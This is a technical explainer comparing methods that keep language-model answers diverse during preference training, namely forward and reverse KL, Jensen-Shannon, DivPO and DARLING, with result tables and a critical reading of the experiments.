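An answer's probability falls exponentially as its reward drops below the best under the reverse KL, but only in inverse proportion to the gap under the forward KL. In the toy problem with the true rewards and β = 0.1, switching from the reverse to the forward KL raises b's probability from 0.7% to 8% and c's from 0.001% to 1%. Like an entropy bonus, the forward KL keeps poor answers along with decent ones, but it does not weaken the preference for answers that are common under the reference policy.

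Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues and sampled 25 answers to each test prompt. Accuracy is an alignment score, and higher values of entropy and distinct-2 mean more variety:

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
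| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Compared with the reverse KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence loses almost no accuracy but adds almost no variety. The forward KL adds the most variety and loses 13 points of accuracy. An α of 0.5 looks like the best compromise, since it has most of the forward KL's variety and is more accurate than the neighbouring values of α, though the difference in accuracy may be noise. In Li, Oh and Li's experiments on Mistral, the reverse KL also had the highest win rate and the forward KL the lowest.

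The variety in this table is mainly in wording. Because the table has only one row per divergence, it doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β or a higher sampling temperature would have produced the same variety with fewer drawbacks.

### Preference pairs chosen for rarity

Entropy bonuses and broader divergences favour rare answers whether they are good or bad. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, avoids this by checking quality first. It leaves the DPO loss unchanged and selects different pairs for it:

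1. Sample many answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put answers near the top of the score range in one pool and answers near the bottom in another. A threshold ρ sets how much of the range each pool covers.
3. Take the most unusual answer from the top pool as the preferred answer and the most ordinary answer from the bottom pool as the rejected one.

For example, if scores range from 1 to 10 and ρ = 20%, an answer must score at least 8.2 to be eligible as the preferred answer. When ρ = 0, the method pairs the best answer with the worst. An answer counts as unusual if the policy gives it a low probability, if it uses words that are rare among the samples, or if a language model picks it as the most different.

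DivPO may also reduce the squeezing effect, because it tends to reject likely answers, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this.

They first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a random person, with a name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. The starting model used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. They drew 10,000 answers from each model and measured variety as the number of different entries divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. ArmoRM is a reward model:

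| Method | Variety | ArmoRM score | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 0.142 | 99.3% |
| DivPO, word frequency | 45.0% | 0.139 | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

DivPO produces far more diverse answers than DPO, with almost no loss of quality. The comparison with the starting model is less reliable, because the diversity measure favours models that give few valid answers. A model that picked evenly from 1,000 names would score about 22% if it gave 4,550 valid answers, but 10% if it gave 10,000. The small drop from the starting model to offline DPO may therefore be an artefact. All the training and testing also used a single prompt, on which variety was the main thing left to learn.

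A harder test asked for five keywords for a story with a given title. With ρ = 30%, DivPO's keywords had 74.6% more unique words than DPO's, and their ArmoRM score was 6.4% lower. ArmoRM had also scored the training answers. The original Llama model then turned each set of keywords into a paragraph-long story, with 16 stories per title:

| Source of keywords | Unique words | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
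| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At ρ = 30%, the advantage over DPO shrinks to 15% in the full stories. No setting beat the starting model on both unique words and quality, so in this test changing ρ mostly trades one for the other.

*DIVE* (2025) reports that selecting training answers for diversity alone could lower accuracy, probably because the most unusual answers include bad ones. To avoid this, it discards extreme outliers before selecting.

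### Rewards for differing from the group

In online training, the reward itself can depend on the other answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues call their version DARLING. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and a classifier sorts them by meaning. The reward for answer yᵢ is

r(x, yᵢ) × (share of the other answers that differ from yᵢ in meaning).

Suppose all eight answers in a group score 1, six share one meaning, and the other two are each unique in meaning. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from this group, because every score equals the group's average. Under DARLING, the six similar answers each receive a reward of 0.29 and the two unique answers each receive 1, so training shifts probability towards the unique ones.

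Multiplying means that an answer with a reward of zero gains nothing by being different. In the toy problem, if a, b and c differ in meaning and the groups are large, an answer with probability q earns r(1 − q) on average. Without the KL penalty, training settles where every answer that keeps any probability earns the same average, with a at two thirds, b at one third and c at zero. An entropy bonus would have kept some probability on c. DARLING still relies on the reward model, and if c scored 5 by mistake, it would get 83% of the probability. The method also needs positive rewards, because among answers that score −1, the product penalises an unusual one more than a common one.

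*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses a related reward to train a model that rewrites fine-tuning data. The reward compares only rewrites that pass a validity check and scores each by how much it adds to the set's diversity, measured by distance between embeddings.

Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 real user prompts with a learned reward. They compared DARLING with GRPO, DivPO and a version of GRPO that raises the reward of answers with low likelihood, much as an entropy bonus does. GPT-4o judged the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

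| Method | Win rate | Distinct meanings | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | 94.1% |
| GRPO, low likelihood rewarded | 45.6% | 3.53 | 93.2% |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| GRPO, low likelihood rewarded | 69.5% | 3.15 | 95.2% |
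| DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

DivPO and the reward for low likelihood both traded some quality for variety. DARLING improved both quality and variety over GRPO at both model sizes, and Li and colleagues credit the higher quality to better exploration during training. That is plausible, since GRPO has little to compare when the responses in a group are near-duplicates. But DARLING also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

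The count of distinct meanings somewhat overstates DARLING's diversity, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier. Li and colleagues also report higher pass@1 and pass@k than with GRPO on competition mathematics, where a program checks the answers and the training uses no preferences.

One of their examples shows a possible side effect of DARLING. A user asks for a single website to try first for a leather wallet and adds that no reasoning is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, the model suggests Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but it explains each choice at length even though the user said this was unnecessary.
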